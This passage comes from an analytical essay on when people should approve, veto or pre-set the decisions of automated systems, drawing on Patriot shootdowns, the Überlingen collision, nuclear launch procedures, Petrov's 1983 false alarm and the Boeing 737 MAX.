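The most useful changes Fogarty and Crowe proposed were small. Fogarty wanted the large screen to be able to show altitude, and the listening window to follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending". Rogers would still have had to approve the shot, but he would have been less likely to approve it for a false reason. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the shootdown as partly a failure of how the military buys systems and develops software, which fits these proposals.

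### Patriot and the aircraft it mistook for missiles

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes it.

John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He says engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But the Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War arrived too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. The Army was pleased with the automatic mode and kept relying on it after the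 war. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, with little effect.

#### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and received no reply. They fired, killing both men aboard.

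The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the missile crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an Australian Army article, reports that three minutes passed between the wrong classification and the aircraft's destruction. Those three minutes must include the missile's flight and may also include time before the crew had to choose.

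More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them and that they would die if they didn't fire. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

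The battery's crew had almost no way to check the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircraft's crew no warning. The aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. With only the classification and a missing reply to go on, the battery's crew could do little except agree with the computer or guess.

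The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. That would have lowered *e*, the share of wrong proposals, before any crew had to judge one within a minute. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

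It is not entirely clear whether this crew was in the loop or on it. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew deciding and launching, which suggests that they approved the shot. Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. The distinction may have made little difference, since the crew had learned to trust the classification and would have either approved the shot or let it proceed.

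#### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a human check before the next shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley calls this a "second look".

Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker to look for a missile, and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

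The commanders were using a switch designed for another purpose as their approval step. The officer thought "ready" was one step short of a decision to fire, but it removed the last obstacle to the software firing. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. He never knowingly approved the shot, so this accident is poor evidence about how well people judge targets. A separate, clearly labelled command to fire might have prevented it.

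He could still have stopped the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley thinks the board showed hindsight bias, since it already knew that the target was false when it judged someone who had had only moments to work that out.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get that permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The strict rule therefore seemed harmless, though it might have done serious harm if the attacks had continued.

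#### What Patriot got right

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the invasion. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight interceptions clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Anyone who wants to slow the system down has to weigh the deaths of the three airmen against the deaths those missiles might have caused.

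The panel attributed the shootdowns partly to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units monitoring them, there were possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war missiles were rare and most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft.

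Hawley counts two wrong engagements out of 11. If we use that share in the missile-defence example and keep its other invented numbers, expected harm is 18.2 units for automatic firing, 18.0 for the veto and 37.5 for approval. A perfect approver would reduce the harm to 16.4, so approval can be worthwhile with this many false targets, but only if approvers are much better than the officer in the example.

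The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and to connect batteries better with other radars. Hawley is warier about the operators, arguing that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic, whatever the official arrangement. The Army had reduced training and crew experience after 1991. It later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley still thought their training was too short and relied too much on rote drills.

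Hawley thinks even good training has limits. The Army general who asked his laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He still accepts highly automated operation against large missile attacks, where operators who insist on checking each shot may be overwhelmed.

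### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had been working normally. All 71 people aboard died.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that reads the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first warns pilots of traffic, and if the danger grows, it tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, they get opposite instructions. In 2002 the pilots had to carry out the advice themselves, so they were in the loop. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart and could also give the pilots orders.

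*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the recorders in both cockpits. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet when those 50 seconds began.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | the controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
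| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | | the captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 21:35:03 | the controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | the crew tell the controller that they are following TCAS |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
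| 21:35:32 | the aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | the aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the warning came, because the copilot had just gone to the lavatory. He began following the advice within about two seconds. The five people in the Tupolev's cockpit discussed theirs. Three seconds after the advice to climb, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed it out. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the order to descend.

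The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice the company's managers had tolerated for years. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. He had no reason to think the Boeing was descending until its crew told him, 13 seconds before the collision.

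The controller's order could still have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. TCAS's advice would also have worked if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

The simple model of approval leaves out this danger because it treats each proposal separately. At Überlingen, the Boeing's manoeuvre was correct but became fatal because the Tupolev crew rejected their own advice. When several people have to act together within seconds, a clear rule about whom to follow can save more lives than good individual judgment. The crews had no such rule. BFU found that the international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly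 contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised the ambiguity of the international rules.

#### Why the machine's advice now comes first

American pilots already put TCAS instructions ahead of the controller's. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written by a pilot.

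A consistent rule in favour of the controller would also have prevented this collision, so the accident alone does not explain why TCAS has priority. It has priority because it is faster. The controller's first order took almost eight seconds to say, and he could speak to only one crew at a time. TCAS advised both crews at the same moment and strengthened its advice as the aircraft got closer. It was also handling only this conflict, while he had other work. Controllers still keep aircraft apart in ordinary traffic, when they have minutes to plan and can see more of the traffic than TCAS can. TCAS takes priority only when that separation has failed.

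A priority rule still depends on a startled pilot, who may respond late, too hard or in the wrong direction. Airbus has therefore developed an autopilot mode that follows the collision-avoidance advice itself and lets the pilot take over. The pilot can veto the maneuver but no longer has to approve it, so the aircraft can still avoid a collision if the pilot freezes.

This suits collision avoidance better than missile defence because a mistaken climb does less harm than a mistaken launch. Climbing a thousand feet unnecessarily usually wastes fuel and alarms passengers, and is easy to reverse, while firing at an aircraft by mistake may kill everyone on board. But TCAS relies on transponders, as did the Patriot crew who queried the Tornado, and it cannot steer pilots around an aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting.

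### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. All six airmen ejected and survived. Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones at the time, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

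Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing people familiar with the incident, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that allied pilots should query an unknown aircraft's transponder and identify the aircraft by sight if there is no friendly answer. The pilot also thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. If the report is right, a human pilot made up to three mistakes of the kind that people fear from automatic weapons.

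The early accounts conflicted, however. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) acknowledged the reports about a fighter but said most people suspected a Patriot battery. Neither article drew on a completed inquiry, and the cause is still too uncertain to use the incident as evidence against either pilots or automation. Even so, the possibility that a pilot made the error is a reminder that people are still under pressure without automation. In December 2024 the crew of another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter as it was about to land on its own carrier.

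### Why accidents are a poor sample

Accidents show how human control can fail, but not how often it does. If Patriot operators in 2003 had rejected 18 false targets besides the two aircraft that were destroyed, they would have caught 90% of the system's mistakes, whereas if they had rejected none, they would have caught 0%. The same two aircraft would have been lost in either case, and the same inquiries would have followed. Hawley's figure of two wrong engagements out of 11 has the same limitation, because he could count only the shots fired, not the false targets that operators rejected.

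Good decisions tend to leave little record. A few minutes before Vincennes fired, its crew challenged an Iranian military patrol plane, was told that it was on a search mission and would keep away, and left it alone. USS Sides's captain correctly dismissed the airliner as a threat. Both decisions are on record only because 290 people died and investigators examined everything that had happened around the same time. If Rogers had held fire for another minute and the airliner had flown past, his decision might have taken up one line in the ship's log.

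Interventions that look harmless can also be dangerous. In June 1988 the crew of the frigate USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn. The pilot complied and came dangerously close to another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. If the controllers had not noticed, the crew might have counted the order as a success.

Missed actions may be even harder to find. If an enemy missile lands because an officer hesitated, the report may describe only an enemy attack, whereas both governments want to know why when a battery destroys a friendly aircraft. An Iraqi aircraft's mistaken attack on USS Stark in 1987 was an exception that changed policy. Afterwards, the US military reminded commanders in the Gulf that they could defend themselves before being shot at. Rogers had the Stark in mind a year later, so a rule meant to prevent failures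 to fire may have contributed to a mistaken decision to fire.

Serious accidents also tend to have many causes, because several protections must fail together. The British inquiry listed eight groups of contributing factors in the Tornado's loss. A working transponder, narrower missile criteria, a better radio link or a little more patience might each have prevented it. Critics of automation and critics of human control can both cite the crew's trust in the system as evidence.

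Exercises can provide some of the data that accidents don't, because the organisers know which targets are false and can count correct refusals, wrong shots and the attacks that crews let through. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Those tests are better evidence that the problem persisted than the wartime losses are, although a crew in a test knows that nobody will die if it waits.

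## When do catastrophic stakes still call for approval in advance?

A Patriot crew that holds fire by mistake may cause as many deaths as one that fires by mistake. Nuclear launch is different, and it best supports the belief that grave decisions need a person's approval. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The country under attack can't know that the launch was a mistake and may fire back within minutes, so one mistaken launch could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

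Waiting to retaliate usually does much less harm. Firing back doesn't stop missiles already in the air, though it might destroy some that the enemy has yet to fire. Retaliation protects people mainly by deterring the attack beforehand. The enemy has to believe that a reply will come, but doesn't have to expect it within ten minutes. A country whose weapons would survive an attack therefore loses little by taking an hour to confirm that it is under attack.

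Requiring approval is also safer than a veto when the human fails to act. If a launch officer collapses, loses contact with headquarters or can't decide, the missiles stay in their silos. This is a reason to prefer approval even if approvers catch no more errors than monitors do, although they catch more in the invented launch example.

### Two keys and a coded lock

The United States requires several approvals between an order and a nuclear launch. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centre that controls a group of Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch keys or switches together, and the controls are too far apart for one person to operate. Normally a crew in a second centre must do the same before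 the missiles launch.

Coded locks, known as permissive action links, prevent a crew from arming a nuclear weapon until higher command approves it by releasing a code. American engineers began fitting them in the early 1960s, when many US weapons were at bases in Europe and officials worried that someone might seize or misuse one.

These approvals work well against a rogue officer, who would need accomplices, but they do little against a mistaken order. A US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers who receive the order may refuse it if they believe it is illegal, but their job is to check that it is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. If a false alarm has misled the president, both officers in the launch centre will find that the codes match and turn their keys. In the model's terms, *h* is close to 100% for forged orders and close to zero for genuine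 orders based on a false alarm.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must never fire without authority, but deterrence requires that it always fire when the country's leaders give a valid order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Requiring more people to approve a launch helps with "never" but makes "always" harder to achieve. In the launch example, adding a second officer stopped more wrong launches but also blocked more right ones.

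The American command network has to serve both aims. It consists of communications and other systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* says its purpose is to ensure that a strike is possible at any time and in any circumstances. This "always" requirement is harder to meet if the person who must approve a strike can't be reached.

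The need for approval from higher command may have conflicted with the need to launch without delay. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros so that a missing code could not hold up a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, the locks appeared to require approval from higher command but did not.

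### Petrov's five minutes

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre near Moscow. A computer there searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and the warning system, Oko, reported one missile launch and then four more.

Petrov later said that he and his colleagues spent the first 15 seconds in shock. The system had already automatically alerted the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Petrov had to juggle telephones, an intercom and flashing maps while another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job. He judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, but could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and none had.

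RFE/RL reports that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such signals had failed. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

Petrov could draw on knowledge that the computer lacked. He expected a nuclear war to begin with a larger attack, and told the Washington Post that "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He was an engineer and knew that the system had flaws. He also waited for other evidence to support the warning, and none came, according to Surf Wiki's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*. Even so, he was far from certain. He spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and Peace Magazine describes his decision as largely a guess.

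His reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles, such as an accidental launch or a strike aimed at Soviet leaders, so it raised *f* as well as *h* in the model. That was a good trade, because the Soviet Union could still have retaliated with most of its arsenal after five explosions, whereas confirming a false alarm might have started a war.

The episode shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake with minutes to decide and millions of lives at stake, but not how often people manage it. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well as Petrov that night, and would have been useless in a real attack. Petrov also may not have prevented a war. His task was to assess the warning, and he could not order or forbid a launch. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have noticed the same lack of confirmation.

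### How much of the hurry is a choice

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* contrasts situations in which leaders have days or weeks to deliberate with launch on warning, which may leave them only minutes. Launch on warning means firing once sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It appeals to countries that keep missiles in silos, because the enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy them. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detecting it, assessing the warning, reaching the president and carrying out an order all take part of that time.

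Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that has several can wait until nuclear explosions confirm an attack and still retaliate. Under that policy, no one has to guess whether an alarm like Petrov's is real, because it will be clear in about 25 minutes. The time available to decide therefore depends on what a government buys and plans for, as well as on how fast missiles fly.

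Nuclear retaliation requires both surviving weapons and someone alive to order their use. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter partly for this reason. By most accounts, once leaders had activated it, Perimeter monitored for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it detected both, the decision passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Perimeter, often called a doomsday machine, also gave a leader who doubted a warning a reason to wait, since the Soviet Union could still retaliate if the warning turned out to be true. The automation gave people more time to decide and left the final approval with them.

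Defenders of high alert argue that silo missiles that couldn't launch quickly would tempt an enemy to strike them first. They also worry that a country that had lowered its alert level would have to raise it again in a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack. Both worries are reasonable, but they are weaker for a country with many of its warheads at sea, because destroying its silos would not prevent retaliation.

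Congress influences this time budget through the annual defence bill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) covers the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved for fiscal year 2027. The bill would authorise $15.3 billion for Columbia-class missile submarines, which help a president wait. It would also reinforce a ban on lowering the alert level of America's land-based missiles, and that ban keeps a hurried launch possible.

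### Promises of human control

In June 2024 the White House said China had refused to match the US policy of restricting AI in decisions about nuclear use, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Five months later, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first such statement, according to *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the White House transcript of a briefing by Biden's national security adviser. France, Russia, Britain, India and Pakistan have made similar commitments, though the wording varies (Arms Control Association, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*).

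A promise of human control is weaker than a promise of human approval, because a government might argue that a system that launched unless a leader stopped it was still under human control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review made a stricter promise, to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because the danger in 1983 was that Oko, which could not launch anything, would misinform the people who could.

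CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) welcomed the American promise as a first step but warned that such commitments could change with time and circumstance. One government also cannot easily check how another uses software inside its command system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledged this problem and recommended that countries limit themselves and use AI to strengthen human oversight.

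The Biden administration set such a limit in its rules for AI in national security. The rules prohibited using AI to remove the human from these decisions and allowed no waivers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. But a later president can replace those rules without the act of Congress needed to repeal a statute.

In June 2026, the Senate committee added a provision to its defence bill that would categorically prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The House committee's version was less specific and mostly required the Pentagon to update its own directive.

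The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated compromise between the two versions. Its announcement does not mention the launch ban, so it does not show whether negotiators kept the ban.

Even if the ban becomes law, it will cover only part of the problem. A president could comply with it and still order a launch because an AI system had reported an attack. The committee also left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons. The War Zone reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command has said AI "has to be part of" the next command network. The most likely use of AI, telling leaders what is happening, therefore falls mostly outside the ban.

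### When the approver is rushed or misinformed

A human decision is no protection if the person has no time to think and only false information. President Carter nearly had to make such a decision on 9 November 1979. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, describes the incident in an account reproduced by the National Security Archive. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the middle of the night about a Soviet missile attack. A second call seemed to confirm it and put the number of missiles at 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to decide how to respond.

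About a minute before he was due to call Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had not detected any launches. Someone had mistakenly loaded a military exercise tape into the computer system. Petrov's rule of thumb would not have helped, because the tape simulated the kind of massive attack that he expected at the start of a real war. Brzezinski learned that the warning was false because someone checked it against sensors that the tape had not affected.

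Independent sensors are a strong check on false alarms, which rarely coincide by chance. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, the two alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But a single fault in a computer that processes both signals could produce both alarms at once. Ground radars also detect a distant missile later than satellites do, because it first has to rise above the horizon. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning therefore uses up some of the few minutes that launch on warning allows.

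AI could give leaders more of those minutes to think by sorting the data faster. But if one AI system merges every source into a single assessment, an officer in Petrov's position may have nothing left to check it against. Presenters at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were more concerned about AI output that was meant for a rapid decision and that nobody could validate than about output people could validate without time pressure. The participants knew of no established process or metrics for judging proposals to use more AI in nuclear command.

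The risk of rushed or misinformed approval is better addressed by improving the conditions for approval than by letting a machine launch by itself, because the machine would act on the same false warning with no one to make a third call.

Approval in advance is justified when acting wrongly is much worse than waiting and the person approving has time and independent information. Neither condition held for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Both held much more fully for the child-welfare screeners, although far fewer lives depended on each decision.

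As the launch example shows, if one of the two harms is much worse than the other, that can partly make up for a weak approver. Even a president with five minutes and a single source of warning is a better safeguard than none, but would still catch far fewer false alarms than one who could wait for radar confirmation or to see whether any warheads exploded.

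## Can human judgment be exercised at the design stage instead?

An approver who has neither time nor independent information adds little to a machine's decision. Santoro proposes that people make the important judgments earlier, when they set a system's thresholds and limits. He explains the idea with the white van example in the Modern War Institute article.

Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have almost no other information. Most white vans are harmless. When one appears, the soldiers look at how it is moving, what time it is, how close it is to known threats and whether its driver is behaving oddly for the area.

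Any person or machine that judges such vans will sometimes attack a harmless one and sometimes let a bomb through. Santoro argues that how much of each risk to accept is a policy question, which soldiers under pressure cannot answer consistently, so their superiors should answer it beforehand and build the answer into the system. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of attacks, but would not second-guess its individual decisions.

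### What a threshold can settle

Suppose a wrong attack kills four civilians, and a bomb that gets through kills 20 people. If every death counts equally, the army minimises deaths by attacking whenever the chance that the van carries a bomb exceeds one in six, which is 4/(4 + 20). At that threshold, five out of six attacks would hit harmless vans. A government that demanded 90% certainty would treat a wrong attack as nine times as bad as a missed one. Few officials would want to publish either figure, but a soldier who decides by instinct also applies a threshold, and the next soldier may apply a different one. Santoro is right that this choice should not depend on who is on duty.

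People can also set the balance badly in advance. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019. Fire alarms in France never call the fire brigade automatically, because that would cause too many false callouts. At Notre-Dame, an employee on his third day on the job received a message that didn't specify where the fire was. A guard had to make a six-minute climb to check, and went to the wrong attic. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. Requiring a human check to avoid false callouts may be sensible for an office block, but it was a poor policy for a medieval oak roof.

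A single threshold won't suit every van either, because a mistaken attack does more harm in a crowded market than on an empty road. Policymakers would have to write a rule for adjusting the threshold, and someone or something would still have to judge how crowded the street was.

The trade-off between the two errors also holds only when the amount of information is fixed. Suppose one white van in 1,000 carries a bomb, and a certain driving pattern appears in half of those vans but in only 1% of harmless ones. A van that drives this way has only a 5% chance of carrying a bomb. If it also shows a second, unrelated sign that is equally informative, the chance rises to 71%. Someone who can check for the second sign lets the army both attack fewer harmless vans and miss fewer bombs. A commander who fixes the threshold in advance may therefore still want a person to approve each attack, if that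 person can supply facts the system lacks.

### What an operator may know that the system doesn't

Santoro doubts that soldiers have much to add. He argues that if their cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the cues aren't that systematic, the soldiers are relying on intuition, which stress and tiredness distort.

A shopkeeper may tell a soldier that the van delivers bread every morning. A model could use that fact only if someone entered it before the model decided. Attackers will also drive differently once they learn which driving patterns the system flags. A patrol might notice the change the same day, while engineers would need to collect new examples and test a new version.

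Critics also object that combat is too varied for any set of training data to cover. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, there is little reason to expect one operator under extreme time pressure to do better. He concludes that rules set in advance matter most in novel situations.

This reply works if the operator and the system have the same evidence. Santoro states this condition when he rejects relying on an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". But in the earlier cases, the people who corrected machines or colleagues usually had more information. The child-welfare screeners had heard the call, and the captain of USS Sides had his own radar picture. Still, the students in the Tomahawk experiment showed that extra information doesn't guarantee a good decision.

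An operator can also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar without knowing what to do about it. If waiting does little harm, recognising this is enough, because the operator can hold off and find out more. Engineers can try to make a system reject unfamiliar cases too, but a model may assign high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. Someone also has to handle the cases the system does reject.

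Santoro (2026) allows for such referrals in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, which recommends limits on fully automated decisions "in high-stakes contexts" and thresholds that trigger human review. This position is much closer to the popular rule than his military article suggests.

In an interview, by contrast, Santoro calls a human veto at the final moment "a false comfort". He gives the example of a driver who insists on going straight when a self-driving car wants to swerve. He says that overriding a system that is working correctly and has the right data defeats the system's purpose. This is true, but overrides exist because the system sometimes isn't working correctly or has the wrong data. Their value depends on whether the driver can tell when that is, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt it.

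### Errors that repeat

Moving judgment to the design stage also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a thousand soldiers each judge one van, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will make about 50 in total, and almost always between 30 and 70. Suppose instead that one model classifies all the vans and has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it wrong every time. The average is still 50 mistakes, but the number will be either zero or a thousand.

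The formulas give the same expected harm for these two arrangements. A government might not consider them equal, because a thousand wrong attacks could turn a whole population against it. Real cases are less extreme, since most flaws affect only some decisions, and soldiers with the same training and equipment share some of their mistakes. But a shared flaw can produce errors as fast as the system acts, as it did in Robodebt.

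Engineers can at least correct a shared flaw everywhere at once. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, imagines software that sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. A supervisor who approved dispatches one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, and overriding some would also affect service in other neighbourhoods. The remedy is to change the training data or the software's objective. His argument for working on the design is persuasive here because the error lies in the pattern of dispatches, not in any single dispatch.

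The same example weakens his claim that errors in routine services are visible, since the bias comes to light only after a series of incidents. The bias may even produce data that conceal it. In a similar hypothetical case from Santoro, extra patrols lead police to record more incidents in an area, which seems to confirm the software's prediction.

Designers may need outsiders to notice such patterns. Santoro worked on medical scheduling software that predicted which patients would miss their appointments and overbooked accordingly. The predictions were accurate, but the software gave Black patients the least desirable slots. The team corrected this by separating the prediction from the scheduling decision and making the algorithm take race into account. Santoro says engineers alone could not have caught the problem, and he credits the team's mix of people, including leaders from the Black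 Women's Health Imperative, who knew the patients affected.

### Watching for drift

Santoro relies on operators in combat to notice when a system starts to go wrong. This gradual change, often called drift, is much easier to spot in a busy service than in combat. If the share of wrong refunds doubles from 5% to 10%, a company that pays 10,000 refunds a week will make 1,000 wrong payments instead of 500, and an auditor who checks a modest sample will see the difference.

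A weapon may fire too rarely for a commander to tell whether its error rate has risen. Patriot fired at only 11 targets in Hawley's count for the 2003 invasion. Suppose a commander decides to investigate after two wrong shots out of 11. If the error rate is still 5%, there is a 10% chance of a needless investigation. If it has doubled, the chance of an investigation is still only 30%. The commander would need to see more than 200 shots to detect the doubling nine times out of ten, with a false alarm only one time in twenty. The commander would also have to know which shots were wrong, and after an attack on a van it may be impossible to establish who or what was inside.

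To work out an error rate, the army would also need to know how many vans the system had examined and let pass. Santoro calls the lack of such counts the "denominator problem" and thinks self-driving cars are the only field that mostly avoids it, because companies must report both crashes and miles driven.

Operators can avoid some of these problems by watching the system's inputs as well as its outputs. A sudden rise in the number of objects labelled hostile, or two sensors that disagree, can reveal a fault before anyone fires. Without such signs, people won't know when to revise the limits they set, and those limits no longer amount to on-the-loop control in Baum and Laux's sense.

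### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how badly design-stage judgment can go wrong. The plane's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the airflow, MCAS automatically moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, so they were on the loop.

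Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the left sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on the Ethiopian flight the gap was 59 degrees. MCAS responded to the false readings by pushing the nose down. When pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, it waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

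Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with an unwanted activation quickly. The table compares its assumptions with what happened.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would easily recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself | Stall warnings and conflicting speed and altitude readings competed for their attention |
| Pilots would immediately correct the movement | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 activations, the last few only partly |
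| Pilots would follow the standard procedure and cut power to the stabiliser's motor | The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft stayed out of balance, and the power was apparently back on before the final dive |
| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | Each crew lost control after several activations |

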